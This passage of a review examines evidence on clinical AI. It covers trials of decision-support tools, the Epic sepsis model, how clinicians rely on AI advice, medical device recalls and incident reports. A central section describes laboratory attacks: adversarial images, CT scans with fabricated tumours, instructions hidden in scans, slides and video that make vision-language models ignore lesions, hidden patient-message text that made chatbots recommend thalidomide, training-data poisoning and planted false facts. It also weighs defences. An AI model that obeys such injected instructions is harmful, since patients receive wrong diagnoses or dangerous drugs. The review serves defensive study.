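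The trial may well have missed a modest benefit, because the researchers designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software that only gives advice. Enrolment also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, in nearly the same clinics, so some of the control group may have recently used the tool and learned from it. None of the 33 serious adverse events was judged to be related to the AI, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

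The notes improved in this trial too, and the panel of six Kenyan family physicians was more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* leads with this result. The prescription data support it less strongly. The trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic decisions for patients with a fever, which were right for 42% of the AI group and 46% of the control group, or in the treatment of high blood pressure or malnutrition. These subgroups were small, but clinicians could also copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the better notes may partly reflect the AI's recommendations.

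Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, designed their study of two Nigerian clinics so that it did not rely on written notes alone. Health workers wrote a plan, saw an LLM's feedback and could then revise the plan. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient and judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests provided a further check. This costs more than reading notes, but the physician can notice things that neither the health worker nor the LLM wrote down.

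### The Epic Sepsis Model, then and now

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) evaluated the Epic Sepsis Model in 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a 63% chance of having a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

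Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had built the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan researchers used a definition of sepsis that didn't depend on clinicians recognising it, and they excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the Michigan study.

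The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and she may then take the high score as independent confirmation of her suspicion. The chatbot in Everett's trial caused a similar problem because it tended to repeat the clinician's diagnoses when it answered after her.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, with the old version running silently for comparison. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the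 new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

This is a clear improvement, but 74% to 87% of flagged patients still don't have sepsis. The 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would catch only about 42% of all cases there. The score threshold needed to reach 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or have far more false alarms.

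When the new version of the model correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. This lead time could save lives if staff act on the alarm. Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy but did not measure whether nurses responded or more patients survived.

Hospitals have been slow to replace the old version. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

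### How often clinicians take the advice

Agweyu and colleagues give unusually detailed figures on this. Their panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the Penda trial and judged both the AI's advice and the clinician's response. The table uses the counts from their diagram of these decisions.

| Clinician's response to the red alert | Alerts | Panel judged the response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
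| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Didn't follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The panel considered 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. On these figures, clinicians relied on the alerts too little. But the panel members had read the AI's advice before they judged the clinician, so the advice may have anchored them too. The review also included only 42 bad alerts, so it is weak evidence about how well clinicians resist bad advice.

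The acceptance rate would have been much less useful without the panel's judgements. Suppose a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases, and two doctors each accept its advice 95 times. One doctor rejects all five errors, while the other accepts all five and rejects five correct recommendations. To tell the two apart, a hospital needs someone to establish the right answer in a sample of cases, including some where the doctor and the AI agreed.

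Clinicians can also appear to accept a tool's advice when they would have made the same decision without it. Penda could measure this because it ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians without access. It tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning that the model's last rating of some part of the visit was still red. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made little difference. A hospital that looked only at the clinicians with the tool would have seen over 60% of visits end without a red alert, and might have concluded that the clinicians were following its advice.

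Penda then coached its clinicians and told each one how their left-in-red rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. Since most of the alerts were sound, pushing clinicians to act on them probably helped. The randomised trial had no such incentives, which may be one reason its results were less impressive.

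The same pressure could do harm if the model got worse or someone tampered with it. By the end of the rollout, at least a tenth of the clinicians were leaving no visits in red. If about 4% of red alerts are bad advice, as the later panel thought, a clinician who clears every one will sometimes replace a good plan with a worse one, or reword the note until the alert goes away. Physicians in the rollout study found a meaningful error in only 46% of the diagnoses left in red, so many of the decisions to leave an alert red may have been reasonable.

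Physicians found errors in 34% of the treatment plans that ended with a green tick. Clinicians who treat the tick as approval will miss these errors, and acceptance rates won't reflect the misses because there was no alert to accept or reject.

Korom and colleagues also argue that clinicians learned from the tool. The share of visits in which at least one part got a red first verdict fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. This is encouraging, because the first verdict comes before the clinician has seen any feedback on that part of the visit. But GPT-4o generated the verdicts, so clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that it rates well. Physicians' ratings of the same clinicians' work after Penda switched the tool off would be better evidence of skill.

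In colonoscopy, pathologists independently determine whether the growths that endoscopists remove are harmless. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomised 1,457 patients at four Taiwanese hospitals and analysed the results for 1,356 of them. The adenoma detection rate was 58.5% with computer-aided detection and 53.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The rate of removing harmless growths hardly changed (4.6% with the software and 4.1% without it), which suggests that the endoscopists dismissed most of the boxes the software drew in error. This comparison is better evidence of appropriate reliance than the number of boxes they acted on.

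The benefit to patients is less certain, since the extra adenomas were mostly tiny and more patients had to return for a colonoscopy within three to five years (10.4% compared with 7.2%). The trial is also relevant to the dispute over the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies. The ADR without CADe was 52.9% in the first half of the trial and 53.7% in the second, so unaided detection showed no sign of worsening. It could still have dropped soon after the endoscopists first used CADe, as in Poland.

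### What clinicians believe

Surveys can record clinicians' fears and what they say they do, but they don't measure clinicians' skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a *Nature* news article (Lenharo, 2026), cites a US survey published in June 2026 in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI.

Lenharo doesn't say how many people responded, how the survey recruited them or how it worded the question, and all three matter. People who already worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. A question that mentions "over-reliance" also encourages agreement, because few professionals would say that relying on something too much is harmless. And a physician who worries about losing skills may not have lost any yet, or may not use AI at all. The 77% is good evidence that many physicians would be interested in measures to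 protect their skills, but it doesn't show whether physicians need them.

Clinicians' praise for a tool should be treated with the same caution. Korom and colleagues surveyed Penda's clinicians anonymously, asking them to rate on a five-point scale how AI Consult changed the quality of their care. All the respondents who had the tool said it improved their care, and 75% said it did so substantially. However, only 36 of the 57 clinicians with access responded, and those who disliked the tool may have been less likely to. The later randomised trial found no clear difference in how patients fared, so the clinicians may have noticed an improvement too small for the trial to detect, or they may have overestimated it.

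Clinicians also rated individual responses positively. They rated about one response in eight, and 94.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up. Even in the first two weeks, when the tool was least popular, only about 13% were a thumbs down. Yet during those weeks clinicians left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who couldn't see them. A hospital that relied on these ratings would have thought the tool was working before it had much effect on what clinicians did.

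Surveys are more useful for finding out about chatbots that clinicians use without their hospital's approval. If a doctor types a case into a chatbot on her own phone, the hospital has no record of the advice or of whether she followed it. Researchers can ask about such use in an anonymous survey, though some clinicians will hesitate to admit to breaking a rule. A single yes-or-no question about using unapproved AI would combine very different risks, so researchers should ask separately about looking up a fact, asking for a diagnosis, and entering details that could identify the patient.

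## Laboratory attacks on clinical AI

In the experiments with planted errors, researchers wrote the wrong advice themselves, but an attacker can make the tool produce wrong advice. Researchers have made image models miss tumours, got chatbots to recommend a drug that causes birth defects, and built models that contain false medical facts. They tested all of these attacks in simulation, so the results show which attacks work and what access each one requires, but not how often anyone will try them in a hospital.

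### Where an attack can enter

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Possible result for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Image or record | A way to change the file before the tool reads it, such as on a disc from another clinic | A missed disease, or a diagnosis of one that isn't there |
| Instructions | A way to put text in front of the model, such as a malicious browser extension | Wrong advice about the patient in question |
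| Training data | The ability to publish material that a developer later collects | Wrong advice on a chosen topic, wherever the model is in use |
| Retrieved documents | A way to add or edit a document that the model looks up | Wrong advice whenever a question calls up that document |
| Model supply chain | A way to alter the model's file before a hospital installs it | Chosen false facts in an otherwise normal model |
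| Connected tools | Any of the above, plus a model with permission to act | A wrong order or a leaked record, possibly before a clinician has seen anything |

An attack on an image usually affects one patient, but an attacker who corrupts training data can affect every hospital that uses the model without access to any of them. The routes also overlap, since a sentence hidden in a scan enters as part of an image but works as an instruction to the model.

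*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of LLM security in health systems, warns that staff can mistake the effects of a model corrupted before deployment for an attack in progress. They might then search the hospital's network for an intruder while the fault remains in the model.

### Changes too small to see

To make an adversarial example, an attacker looks for the change to the input that does the most damage within a size limit:

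δ* = argmax L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is the correct diagnosis, f is the model and δ is the change to the image. The loss, L, measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. The limit ε might allow each pixel to become lighter or darker by at most one step on a 256-level scale. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal settings to make the loss small, whereas the attacker keeps those settings fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss large.

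A simplified example shows why such tiny changes can matter. Suppose that software scores a scan of one million pixels by multiplying each pixel's brightness by a weight of either 0.0001 or −0.0001 and adding up the results. If random noise shifts every pixel's brightness up or down by one step, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.1. An attacker who knows the weights can shift each pixel in the direction that raises the score, so the same one-step changes raise it by 100. Real models are more complicated, but the example shows why a model that performs well on noisy images may still be easy to attack.

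An attacker benefits from having a copy of the model. Without one, the attacker can sometimes learn enough from the model's answers or from a similar model. The attacker also needs a way to change the image between the scanner and the software.

Finlayson and colleagues (2019) brought this problem to a wide medical audience in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, an article in *Science*. They pointed to fraud as a motive. A clinic paid for each procedure could alter its images so that an insurer's software approves more procedures, and its clinicians would be no safeguard because the clinic itself is the attacker.

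When the attacker is an outsider, a doctor has a fairly good chance of catching an adversarial example if she reads the scan herself, because the lesion is still visible. If she looks closely only at the scans the software flags, she will miss the scans that the attacker has kept it from flagging.

### Scans with false anatomy

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues altered the visible anatomy in three-dimensional CT scans. Their software filled in part of a scan with new tissue to add or remove a lung cancer. It used generative adversarial networks, in which one model makes fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones, until the fakes become convincing.

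Three radiologists then diagnosed 70 tampered and 30 authentic scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had a false tumour and missed the cancer in 94% of those whose tumour the software had removed. A leading lung cancer screening model misdiagnosed all the tampered patients.

Having both a radiologist and an AI read each scan would give little protection against this attack, because both see the same altered image. A biopsy would probably reveal before surgery that an added tumour was fake, but a patient whose scan looks clear would not be sent for one, so a removed tumour could stay hidden until the patient has another scan or develops symptoms.

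A sample of three radiologists is too small to estimate how often the profession would be fooled, but these three were wrong too consistently for chance to be a likely explanation. Image generation has improved greatly since 2019, so newer fakes may be harder to spot.

### Instructions hidden in images

Vision-language models can also treat text in an image as an instruction. Conventional CADe software doesn't have this weakness, because it detects polyps and can't follow written instructions.

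Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested such attacks with images from 18 patients who had obvious, confirmed cancers. The images included liver scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides. The researchers asked each model to describe the image and inserted an instruction to ignore the lesion. The instruction appeared in the typed prompt, in the image itself or in an image that came just before. In the abstract, they report 594 attacks on four models, but the group sizes in the results add up to 509.

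| Model | Lesions missed without the instruction | Lesions missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Even without an attack, the models missed between a sixth and two fifths of lesions that the researchers had chosen because they were easy to see. A careful hospital would not have relied on these models for diagnosis. Every image showed a cancer, so the study couldn't test the opposite attack, which makes a model report a tumour that isn't there.

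Tiny or faint text worked about as well as large, clear text against GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text had less effect on the Claude models, perhaps because they often failed to read it. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of lesions with clear text and 14% with faint text. The 14% is lower than its miss rate with no attack, which suggests that these subgroups are too small for precise comparisons.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in video. They gave four models 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies and asked, for example, whether there was bleeding or a polyp. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on unaltered clips, with 80% accuracy. A false status line shown in the corner throughout the clip lowered this to 50%. The other three models' accuracy fell from 65–74% to 16–24%.

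The accuracy of GPT-o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 44% even when the false line appeared only in the first frame of each clip, about one frame in 750. The attack could make models miss bleeding or report it where there was none. Qwen 2.5-VL correctly judged 70% of the clips without bleeding, but only 3% when the status line falsely indicated bleeding. This test used only ten clips, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

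### Pen marks on pathology slides

Pathologists often write on glass slides to mark a suspicious area or record a finding. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues tested how these markings affect three vision-language models. The paper was published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, according to EKFZ for Digital Health, a research centre in Dresden that helped lead the work.

The researchers added handwritten-style labels to digital slides. They asked the models for the stage of a bowel cancer, the number of lymph nodes containing cancer, or the mutation in a thyroid cancer. On slides without labels, the models averaged 52%, 31% and 64% on these tasks. All three models scored 0% when the label was wrong. Two scored 100% with correct labels, and GPT-4o scored 84%.

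A misleading logo had almost the same effect. The researchers put a watermark from an invented ovarian cancer centre on prostate cancer slides, and one from an invented prostate cancer centre on ovarian cancer slides. The models then named the right organ in at most 9% of cases.

Many ordinary slides carry such marks. Five German pathology departments each checked at least 100 randomly chosen cases and found pen marks on an average of 18.1% of slides. Two thirds of the marked slides had readable text, so a model could read writing on about one slide in eight. Some of this text was only a case number or a hospital name.

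Most diagnostic notes are presumably correct, so a model that copies them will usually be right. But it adds nothing to what the pathologist already knew, and she may take its answer as independent confirmation of her diagnosis. The first Epic Sepsis Model had a similar fault, because a doctor's antibiotic order raised its score.

Correct notes can also make a model look better in testing than it is. If a third of the slides in a test set had the right answer written on them, a model that copied those answers and diagnosed only half of the other slides correctly would still score about 67%. Anyone testing a pathology model therefore needs to know which slides have writing on them.

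### Chatbots that give dangerous advice

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and chatbots. The researchers secretly added text to the patient's message in half of the conversations. Some additions steered the model towards a product such as red ginseng, and others cited invented studies or guidelines in support of a dangerous drug.

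Three small commercial models gave the unsafe advice in 102 of 108 attacked conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the unsafe advice persisted after the patient asked about safety.

The paper reports a success rate of 33 out of 36 for the most harmful scenarios. But it lists five such scenarios with nine conversations each, and the failures it describes imply a rate of 42 out of 45. The paper seems to have swapped the figures for the two highest levels of harm, which makes little difference to the result.

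In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tested one scenario on three of the strongest models of the time. The patient was pregnant and nauseous, and the hidden text promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four of five. None recommended it without the hidden text. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as about 50%, and newer models may be more resistant. But these results give no reason to assume that more capable models are safer.

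In this second test, malicious code in the patient's browser changed the message before it reached the model. An attacker with that much control could instead rewrite the answer on the screen, so even a model that resisted every hidden instruction would offer little protection. Resistance to prompt injection matters more when the attacker can only supply something for the model to read, such as a referral letter.

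### Documents and connected tools

Many LLM products look up documents before they answer, such as a hospital guideline, a web page or the patient's own record. Lee and colleagues cite attacks of this kind on software that searches the web or processes documents, but didn't test one themselves.

An attacker may not need to give the model an instruction. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a test of 20 LLMs. For some of the test material, the researchers inserted a single false recommendation into real hospital discharge notes. A filter that looks for text addressed to the model would probably miss such a recommendation, because it is a sentence about the patient's care.

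The risk grows when the LLM is an agent, meaning it can operate other software. An agent that can read records and send messages might pass private data to an outsider. Clusmann and colleagues list the theft of private data among the known uses of prompt injection. If the agent can also write orders, a wrong dose might reach the pharmacy before the doctor has read the order, so her review would no longer be a safeguard.

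None of the image, video and conversation studies described here tested an agent connected to a hospital's records. Any estimate of how often such an attack would succeed there is an inference from other kinds of software.

### False facts inside the model

Data poisoning takes longer than the other attacks, but the attacker may not have to break into any system. Much of the text that LLMs learn from comes from the web, so an attacker can publish false text there and hope that developers collect it.

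Alber and colleagues (2025) studied how much false text a data-poisoning attack would take. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they inserted AI-written medical misinformation into The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. When they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) with false claims about vaccines, harmful content increased by 4.8%. The replaced tokens were 0.001% of the total, or about 2,000 articles. The researchers generated 150,000 articles in 24 hours.

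A rise of 4.8% is modest, but *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes how the poisoned models performed as well as before on standard tests, which is more worrying. A hospital couldn't identify a poisoned model by comparing test scores. Some poisoned models are even harder to detect, because they give the attacker's answer only when a particular trigger appears in the input. Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find it.

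The attacker gives up a lot of control in return. The developer may filter out the false articles, and the attacker can't choose which patient the false advice reaches or when.

Someone who can alter the finished model has more control over what it gets wrong. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) changed 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The change planted false medical facts of their choosing while the model kept its performance on other tasks.

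The attacker then has to get a hospital or developer to use the altered copy. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* explains why this is plausible. Training an LLM takes so much computing power that researchers share finished models, and clinical researchers often build on them. Developers may also train a shared model further on a smaller set of medical examples. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* treats this further training as another target.

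### Whether a clinician would notice

Of the studies that attacked images or video, only the CT study asked clinicians to read the manipulated material. Clusmann and colleagues say that people are unlikely to notice tiny or faint text in a scan, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a surgical team watching the screen is not a sufficient safeguard. Both claims are plausible, but neither group tested its claim on clinicians.

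Zhang and colleagues also tested false text that looked like a routine equipment readout. It lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy on clips with bleeding from 80% to 50%, as much as the obvious status line did. It affected Gemini 2.5 Pro much less, and that model still recognised bleeding in 93% of attempts, compared with 77% under the obvious attack. An attacker may therefore have to choose between text that people overlook and text that reliably misleads the model.

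A surgeon can catch the error without noticing the false text, though. She can see that a patient is bleeding, and she can see a lesion in a scan with a hidden instruction, because the instruction changes only the model's answer. Catching the error depends on whether she would look for the lesion and recognise it without the AI's help. Doctors who followed wrong advice in earlier trials would probably follow it just as often if an attacker had caused it, because the advice looks the same on the screen.

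A surgeon who checks the model's reasoning may not notice the error either, because the reasoning could be a consistent but false account of the operation. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to describe the colour, flow, source and amount of any blood before deciding whether there was bleeding. The false status line made these descriptions less accurate too, particularly those of flow and amount.

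False facts are a different problem because the doctor can't check them by looking at the patient. Most doctors would reject thalidomide for morning sickness, so Lee's most alarming scenario is one of the easiest for a clinician to catch. The simulated patients lacked that knowledge. A doctor who asks about a rare drug interaction would have much the same trouble spotting a false answer unless she checks another source.

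### From a working attack to a likely one

Several things have to happen before an attack harms a patient:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(attack reaches the model) × P(model gives the wrong answer) × P(clinician acts on it and the patient is harmed)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The experiments with chatbots and vision-language models measured only the third probability. Suppose a hospital has a 1% chance each year of an attack that reaches its model, and clinicians stop half of the wrong answers before they cause harm. Both of these numbers are invented. If the attack works 94% of the time, as in Lee's main experiment, the chance of harm is about 0.5% a year.

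Nobody has good figures for the first two probabilities. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence about how common prompt injection attacks are or how much harm they do. News coverage can make them seem more common than the evidence suggests. In *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*, Behrends (2026) presents an example of a hidden instruction in a CT scan alongside cases described as real-world, but the CT example comes from Clusmann and colleagues, who ran their attacks entirely in simulation.

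There is reason to think deliberate attacks on diagnoses are rare. Criminals who get into a hospital's network can make money more directly through ransomware. The pen-mark study also describes malicious attacks on vision-language models as hypothetical, because no such model was then licensed as a medical device.

That reassurance covers only authorised devices. Doctors already use LLMs that are not authorised as medical devices. If a doctor pastes a referral letter into a chatbot, whoever wrote the letter could influence the answer through prompt injection, which takes much less skill than forging a CT scan.

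Accidental versions of the attack are probably far more common than deliberate ones. About one slide in eight in the German departments had readable writing on it, so a vision-language model in routine use there would process such slides every day. Wrong notes are presumably rare, but a busy laboratory would eventually produce some by mistake.

### What the defences leave open

The simplest defence is to give the model extra instructions. Clusmann and colleagues reminded the models to act ethically, which reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not clearly help the other three models. In the pen-mark study, an instruction to focus on the tissue and ignore labels made no clear difference. Accuracy with misleading labels or watermarks stayed below 7% for all three models tested.

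Another possible safeguard is to have a second model check the first. Clusmann and colleagues prompted a second copy of each model to look for malicious content and correct any errors in the answer, but this also failed for three of the four models. The second copy read the same image, including the hidden instruction, so it could be misled in the same way. A different model might do better, but not if the attacker had falsified the scan or record that both models read.

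Hospitals could instead remove text from images before the model processes them. Clusmann and colleagues suggest masking the labels on slides, which should work well for notes in the empty margin. Masking is harder when the markings are on the tissue, as they were on 44.7% of the marked slides in the German departments. Some text is also useful, such as the letter on an X-ray that marks the patient's left side. Masking text does not protect against adversarial examples or false anatomy, which contain no text.

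Digital signatures protect against those attacks better. The scanner attaches a code to each image, which lets the hospital's software detect any later change to the file. A signature can't reveal a change made before the scanner signed the image, and it doesn't protect against a poisoned model. An image with a pen mark also passes the check if the mark was on the slide when it was scanned.

To guard against poisoned models, Alber and colleagues proposed checking model outputs against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between, for example, drugs and diseases. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the check caught 91.9% of harmful outputs and that about four in five of its warnings were correct. It can catch false claims caused by either poisoned data or unintentional errors. But the knowledge graph may be out of date, and the check can't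 detect when a drug that treats the disease is wrong for a particular patient.

The share of warnings that are correct would also fall in a hospital where harmful outputs are rarer than in the test. Suppose half the outputs were harmful in the test but only one in 100 in the hospital. If the check caught the same share of harmful outputs and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless ones as in the test, only about 4% of its warnings would be correct, and clinicians would soon learn to dismiss them.

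Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring whether a model's observations contradict its conclusion, and their results give this some support. Under attack, one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's four observations about bleeding was right in 90% of attempts, but its conclusion was right in only 77%. In at least 13% of attempts, therefore, the observation was right and the conclusion wrong, which a monitor could have flagged. A monitor would have missed any attempt in which the attack had corrupted both.

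Restricting what a model can do doesn't depend on detecting the attack. If an agent can draft an order but only a doctor can sign it, a hidden instruction alone can't get the drug sent to the ward. An agent that can't contact outside systems also has fewer ways to leak a record. These limits make the agent less useful, since the doctor has to read and sign each order. They also don't prevent the agent from giving wrong advice, and the doctor may still sign an order based on it.

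## Recalls, injuries, cyberattacks and outages

Researchers use incident reports, recalls and lawsuits to find out what has gone wrong with clinical AI in hospitals, since laboratory attacks show only what could. A single well-documented report can establish that a failure happens, and sometimes how. But researchers can't calculate a failure rate from these reports, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how often clinicians used the device without trouble.

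According to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives over two million reports a year of suspected device-related deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. It publishes them in its MAUDE database. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, FDA cautions that these reports alone can't establish how common an event is or what caused it. Some reports are inaccurate, and often nobody has verified that the device caused the event.

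Under-reporting is probably worse for decision support than for most devices, because a clinician has to notice an error before reporting it. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has stopped. If software misses a lesion and the doctor misses it too, no one can report the error until the disease becomes apparent, perhaps years later. Automation bias therefore lets errors through and keeps them from being reported. A hospital whose doctors check the AI carefully may even file more reports than one whose doctors accept its output without checking.

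*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined MAUDE reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found much of the information missing, vague or misleading. The reports contained nothing about some of the main risks of AI, such as training data that does not represent the patients. This is partly because each report describes one event, and a tool that works badly for one group of patients may produce errors that look unremarkable one at a time.

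Many reports about AI devices may have nothing to do with AI. The February 2026 Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

Even a report that seems to concern the algorithm can be hard to interpret. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed rhythm. It attributed some of the others to how the data were displayed, and had told FDA that some involved "user confusion". The algorithm could therefore have failed 16 times or only once, and Medtronic, which has the best access to the evidence, also has an interest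 in the answer. A confusing display can also mislead a doctor even if the algorithm is right.

### How often manufacturers recall AI devices

Recalls are somewhat better evidence than individual reports, because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs fixing. In the US, a manufacturer may carry out a recall by correcting the device where it is, for example with a software update, rather than removing it from the hospital.

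*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall records in November 2024. It found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events, and delayed or lost function for 44.

Of the 182 recall events, 43.4% happened within a year of the device's clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route. This doesn't show that manufacturers recall AI devices twice as often, because the figure measures only how soon recalls happened. The comparison is also a little unfair to AI devices, since many are new and a recently cleared device can only have had an early recall.

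They addressed that problem by estimating how long devices went without a recall. An estimated 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. The risk in the first year was roughly twice the yearly average over the next two, so faults seem to be found early.

The researchers counted a device as clinically validated if FDA's public summary of it reported tests on patient data. Devices without such validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

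*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in an overlapping set of 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled by August 2024. It also found an even larger gap between pure software and software combined with hardware.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
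| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information on studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, software combined with hardware still had more than four times the hazard of recall (the chance of recall at any given time among devices not yet recalled). Devices with missing information on clinical studies had 1.39 times the hazard of those with a study, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52. That interval includes no difference, so the abstract's claim that these devices were more likely to be recalled is stronger than the evidence.

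Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for hardware, so some of their figure of 2.8 may reflect the difference between machines and pure software. The newer analysis may underestimate the effect of poor testing, because it also adjusted for the faults that users had reported. If poor testing leads to faults and faults lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of that effect. The link between validation and recalls is plausible, but these studies can't show how many recalls better testing would prevent.

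Calling a device "validated" can also mean very little. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* looked at the same 43 recalled devices and found a reported clinical study for 13 of them. Only four of those 13 included details of the study design.

A device without a recall isn't necessarily safe. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may press these companies to launch products quickly. Another possibility is that larger companies have more customers to come across faults and more staff to investigate them. A small company that never looks for faults could have no recalls even if its devices were faulty.

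Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 22 had no matching problem report in MAUDE or in the European safety notices they searched. They matched reports by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some. Even so, a hospital that relied only on published problem reports might have had no warning of problems with roughly half of these devices.

Among the recalled devices that had reports, the most common problems concerned usage, which includes clinicians not using the software as the manufacturer expected. Twelve devices had reports of usage problems, compared with 11 for software faults and 10 for wrong or unexpected output. This suggests that testing the algorithm alone would miss some problems, though it doesn't establish that misuse caused the recalls.

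### Injuries in sinus surgery

Surgeons who treat chronic sinusitis, an inflammation of the sinuses, work close to the brain and the carotid arteries that supply it. The TruDi Navigation System shows them where their instruments are inside the patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system.

Reuters found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. According to these unconfirmed reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. One patient leaked the fluid that surrounds the brain, another had a punctured skull base, and two had strokes after damage to a major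 artery.

The jump from eight reports to 100 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the device became more dangerous. As a hypothetical example, if surgeons had used TruDi in 1,000 operations before the change and 12,500 after it, there would have been eight reports per 1,000 operations in both periods. Surgeons may also have become more willing to report problems after hearing about earlier ones.

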